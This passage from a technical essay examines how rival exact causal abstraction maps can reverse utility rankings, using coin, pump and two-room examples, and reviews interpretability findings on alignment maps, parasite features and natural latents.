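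The label-swapping counterexample from Zennaro and colleagues works in the same way. A treatment T affects a mediator, which affects an outcome Y, and the coarse model leaves out the mediator. Keeping both labels and swapping both labels each give an abstraction error of zero, although the two actions are worth 0.62 and 0.38. In their setting, the reward discrepancy s can reveal the swap, for which it is about 0.49, because the fine rewards are specified separately from the coarse ones. A pullback defines the fine utility as the utility of the coarse image, so s is zero for every map and can't reveal the swap.

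The original pump example has the same weakness. Its success rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 stay the same if we count idle pumps instead of running ones and record failure instead of success. This relabelling gives a second exact map, τ(x1, x2, y) = (2 − x1 − x2, 1 − y), with the following values for u = 10Y − 2S.

| Pumps running | Value if S counts running pumps | Value if S counts idle pumps |
|---|---|---|
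| Neither | 1 | 5 |
| One | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 5 | 1 |

Anyone using the rival map would switch both pumps off.

### Two identical rooms

Rival maps can also pick out different parts of the fine model. Suppose a house has two identical rooms. A room with a heater is warm 90% of the time, and a room without one is warm 20% of the time. The coarse model describes a single room. H is whether the room has a heater, W is whether it is warm, and the utility is u = W. One map takes H and W from room 1, and the other takes them from room 2. Both maps are exact for actions that decide which rooms get heaters.

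| Heaters | Value if the map reads room 1 | Value if the map reads room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Room 1 only | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Room 2 only | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Both rooms | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If there is only one heater, moving it from room 2 to room 1 either raises or lowers utility by 0.7, depending on the map. The rooms don't have to be alike in every respect for both maps to be exact. The fine model could also record that room 1 is blue and room 2 is green, because neither map uses the colour.

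### Symmetries and rankings

The coin and pump examples are instances of a general rule. The derivation below requires only Rubenstein and colleagues' definition of exactness, and it does not appear in any of the papers discussed here.

A symmetry of the coarse model is a relabelling that leaves its predictions unchanged. It consists of a rearrangement σ of the coarse states and an order-preserving rearrangement ρ of the coarse interventions such that

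P(σ(Z) = z | do(j)) = P(Z = z | do(ρ(j))), for every coarse intervention j and coarse state z.

If (τ, ω) is exact, then for every allowed fine intervention i,

P(σ(τ(X)) = z | do(i)) = P(σ(Z) = z | do(ω(i))) = P(Z = z | do(ρ(ω(i)))).

The left-hand equality holds because (τ, ω) is exact, and the right-hand one because σ and ρ form a symmetry. So composing τ with σ, and ω with ρ, gives another exact map.

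Let V(j) be the expected utility of the coarse intervention j. The fine action i is worth V(ω(i)) under the original map and V(ρ(ω(i))) under the relabelled one. The two maps therefore rank all fine actions alike only if

V(j) ≥ V(k) exactly when V(ρ(j)) ≥ V(ρ(k)), for all coarse interventions j and k.

In other words, the symmetry must preserve the ranking of actions that u induces. With finitely many actions, it can exchange only actions of equal value. With infinitely many, it can change the values and still preserve the ranking. Suppose an action sets a dial to any number x, and the utility is x plus some noise. Adding 1 to every label raises the value of every action by 1, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

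The verdicts must agree if the relabelling leaves u unchanged, so that u(σ(z)) = u(z) for every coarse state z. This holds, for example, for someone who cares only whether the copy matches the coin, and setting A to either value is then worth 0.9 under both maps.

Symmetries of the fine model can also produce rival maps. Swapping the two rooms before applying one map gives the other map, but swapping the two pumps makes no difference because τ only counts them.

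*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows that, for deterministic models, two constructive abstractions that group the fine values in the same way can differ only in how they label the coarse values. A person who knows every group may therefore not know which group is the good one. More generally, *Operationalising Relative Causal Knowledge* (2026) notes that several maps may fit the same fine and coarse distributions.

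Zaghw and colleagues also ask when one can change the fine variables without losing an abstraction. Their theorem covers invertible changes that don't mix fine variables from different coarse variables' groups, though they may move variables to new positions. These changes preserve every constructive abstraction built on those groups, if one updates the map to match. Any other invertible change breaks at least one of these abstractions. With the updated map, each fine state also keeps its pulled-back utility under its new description. A problem arises when someone has the new description but has lost the old map, and must find one again from the structure of the two models.

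### Maps that can fit anything

The coin has only two exact maps of this kind, but a neural network can have a great many. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies tests of whether a network carries out a given algorithm. The researcher first looks for an alignment map, an invertible function that re-describes a layer's activity so that some of the new coordinates stand for the algorithm's inner variables. The researcher then runs the network on one input, replaces those coordinates with their values from another input, and compares the output with the algorithm's prediction. The share of outputs that match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

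Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network perfectly, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
3. Every layer has settings that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
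5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, the map can recover the original input from a layer and return whatever setting leads to the output the algorithm requires. The theorem covers only interventions that use values some input could produce, which are the ones researchers usually test. Sutter and colleagues call the construction a form of extreme overfitting.

They also tried to find such maps in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango, followed by "Kristi gave it to", and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tried to match to the model has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160-million and 410-million models learned the task, but flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. Flexible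 maps also matched the fully trained 31-million and 70-million models to the algorithm, though less accurately.

The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer map was almost perfect at every step, even before training, while the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's progress more closely. In a separate task, determining whether two equality tests have the same result, the most complex maps exceeded 80% accuracy on small random networks.

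The theorem doesn't explain the results for networks that cannot do the task, since they violate its fifth assumption. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the map. For one algorithm in the equality task, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the most flexible maps tried were too small. Accuracy on the language task was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, as would be expected if the map had merely memorised its examples.

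How much this matters for a utility depends on which variables the utility uses. Sutter and colleagues fix the map for inputs and outputs in advance, so a utility over the network's answers, such as "Juana" or "Kristi", has the same pullback under all their maps. But if a utility depends on an inner variable, such as whether the network has registered the order of the names, a flexible map can match that variable to almost any pattern of activity. High accuracy would then be poor evidence that the pullback describes what the person cares about. Sutter and colleagues also cite a finding by Méloux and colleagues that one algorithm can match different parts of the same network, much as one coarse model matched both rooms.

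Jørgensen has posed a puzzle in which the choice of map affects the coarse model's predictions but not the pulled-back utility. Suppose two wall switches always move together, but only switch 1 controls the relay that lights a lamp. The coarse model has one switch, a relay and a lamp. A map that reads the coarse switch from switch 2 passes every test, including tests that force the relay on or off. If light is worth 10, the lamp's pulled-back utility is the same whichever switch the map uses. But if someone separates the switches and turns on only switch 2, the coarse model under this map predicts a utility of 10 even though the lamp stays off.

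One remedy is to state that the coarse model holds only while the switches match. But passing a finite set of tests doesn't reveal which condition to state, because some other fine model will always behave identically on every tested input and differently on an untested one.

### Ways of choosing a map

Zennaro and colleagues suggest requiring the map to preserve the order of rewards. This excludes the swapped coin if we already know that B = 1 is better than B = 0. So the requirement uses a little of the information that the pullback was supposed to provide. Knowing that success is better than failure is enough to reject the map that counts idle pumps. The requirement doesn't help with the two rooms, where warm ranks above cold under both maps.

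They also point out that exact symmetries may be rare, because real causes usually have asymmetric effects. Their own example is asymmetric when nobody intervenes. T equals 0 in 80% of cases, and swapping the labels would make that 20%. The swap passes only because the allowed interventions all set T, so it would fail if the tests included "do nothing". Testing more interventions helps in such cases, but with a fair coin and a symmetric copying error there is no further test on A or B to add.

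Small asymmetries also do little in practice to rule out rival maps. Suppose the coin's copy is right 90% of the time for heads and 89% for tails. The swap is no longer exact, but its abstraction error is only 0.01. Detecting this difference at two standard errors takes about 3,600 trials with the coin set to tails. Even after detecting it, a researcher who accepts approximate abstractions might not reject the swap, although it still reverses the verdict. In this respect, rival maps are harder to separate than the local optima that de Blanc's search found, which had different scores.

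Another common proposal is to prefer simple maps, but swapping labels is hardly more complicated than keeping them, and room 2 is as simple as room 1. For neural networks, simplicity usually means linear maps. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), some researchers consider this too permissive and others too restrictive.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can also pass the test for the wrong reason. A linear map can link one direction of activity that separates a network's inputs to an unrelated direction that steers its output. They trained such a map on a nonsensical grammar rule, under which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". The map could use the subject's gender to control the verb, although the language model had learned no such rule. They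 prove that such linear maps exist if the inputs are well enough separated and clustered, and give a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

Their other main case, which looks more plausible, is Llama 3.1 8B adding two-digit numbers, which it does with 99.1% accuracy. One hypothesis is that the network stores whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a two-dimensional part of the network's activity where such replacements worked, but deleting that part lowered accuracy only to 98.8%, while deleting random parts of the same size left accuracy at about 99.1%. Networks can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the network was using something else to carry. Deletion checks like this are worth adding to any test of a map, particularly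 when a utility depends on the inner variable.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which concepts are sure to carry over from one model to another. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of two observations, X1 and X2, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Each latent must make X1 and X2 independent once its value is known, a condition called mediation. Alice wants her latent to be a function of Bob's, whichever one he has chosen.

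They prove that Alice can guarantee her latent is a function of Bob's exactly when her latent also satisfies redundancy, meaning that either observation alone determines it. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either X1 or X2 as his latent. Each satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent must be a function of each. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately natural, because one can estimate it from any sizeable part of the gas, and distant parts are roughly independent given the temperature.

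If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each latent determines the other. The two latents therefore sort outcomes into the same cells, but they can label those cells differently. For example, if B were a perfect copy of a binary variable A, both A and 1 − A would be natural latents over A and B. If Alice used A and Bob used 1 − A, they could work out that his 0 is her 1 by comparing what they observe, because the theorem assumes that they share the observations. Someone who has only the structure of two models can't match the labels this way.

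Natural latents also don't always exist. With a copying error of 0.1, every combination of A and B is possible, so only a constant can be computed from A alone and also from B alone, and a constant cannot explain their correlation. The theorem allows approximation, but A is a poor approximate latent because knowing B leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about A.

In the two-room example, the natural latent depends on the observations. If both come from perfect thermometers in room 1, it is that room's warmth. If each observation includes a reading from both rooms, it is the pair of temperatures. This is sensible, but it doesn't determine which room's warmth has utility. The conditions also concern a single probability distribution and do not involve interventions, so they would have to supplement a test of exactness rather than replace it.

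### Fixing the labels from outside

Jørgensen and colleagues would judge a coarse model by whether it correctly predicts the effects of real actions, rather than by whether it is a valid abstraction of some other model. They show that a τ-abstraction can turn a model that meets this standard into one that does not. For the coin, we could specify in advance that do(A′=1) means placing the coin heads up and that B′=1 means the copy shows heads. Then only the map that keeps the labels fits both rules.

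The experiment by Zaghw and colleagues also relies on outside information. They trained neural networks to compress artificial data into two blocks of numbers, then used examples labelled with the true values of two concepts to find out which block represented which concept. They could then change one concept in a reference network and transfer the change to four other networks. The error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 when the networks reconstructed their inputs. Six further networks had failed an earlier check on reconstruction, so the result applies only to networks that had learned the data well.

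I think labels of this kind are the most reliable remedy. The condition u(σ(z)) = u(z) implies that they only need to rule out relabellings that change the utility. One labelled success would be enough in the pump example, and the owner of the house only has to say which room matters.

### Keeping every map

If nothing outside the models determines which exact map to use, one could keep them all and accept only the conclusions that hold under every one. This works for the house when there are two heaters. Heating both rooms is at least as good as any other option under either map, so the owner can do that without deciding which room the coarse model describes. With one heater, the best room to put it in depends on the map.

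Unanimity cannot rank two actions that a symmetry exchanges, because the action that is better under one map is worse under the other. It gives no ranking for the coin or the pumps. For a utility over the inner variables of a neural network, it would rank very few pairs of actions if the maps were unrestricted.

Averaging over the maps always gives a ranking, but it needs weights. With equal weights, both coin actions are worth 0.5 and all the pump settings are worth 3. If the map that counts running pumps has weight w, running both is worth 1 + 4w and running neither is worth 5 − 4w, so any w above 0.5 favours running both. w can't be estimated from data from the two models, because rival exact maps fit the data equally well and new evidence of the same kind leaves their relative weights unchanged. The weights have to be based on something else, such as what the person who wrote the utility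 function probably meant.

Averaging also needs a common scale. The maps in these examples share one because they use the same coarse utility. Suppose each room has its own coarse model, and the utility for room 2 is written as 2W. This changes no choice within that model. But with equal weights, putting the only heater in room 1 is worth ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.65, and putting it in room 2 is worth ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 1.8 = 1. The change of units alone has turned a tie between the rooms into a preference for room 2.
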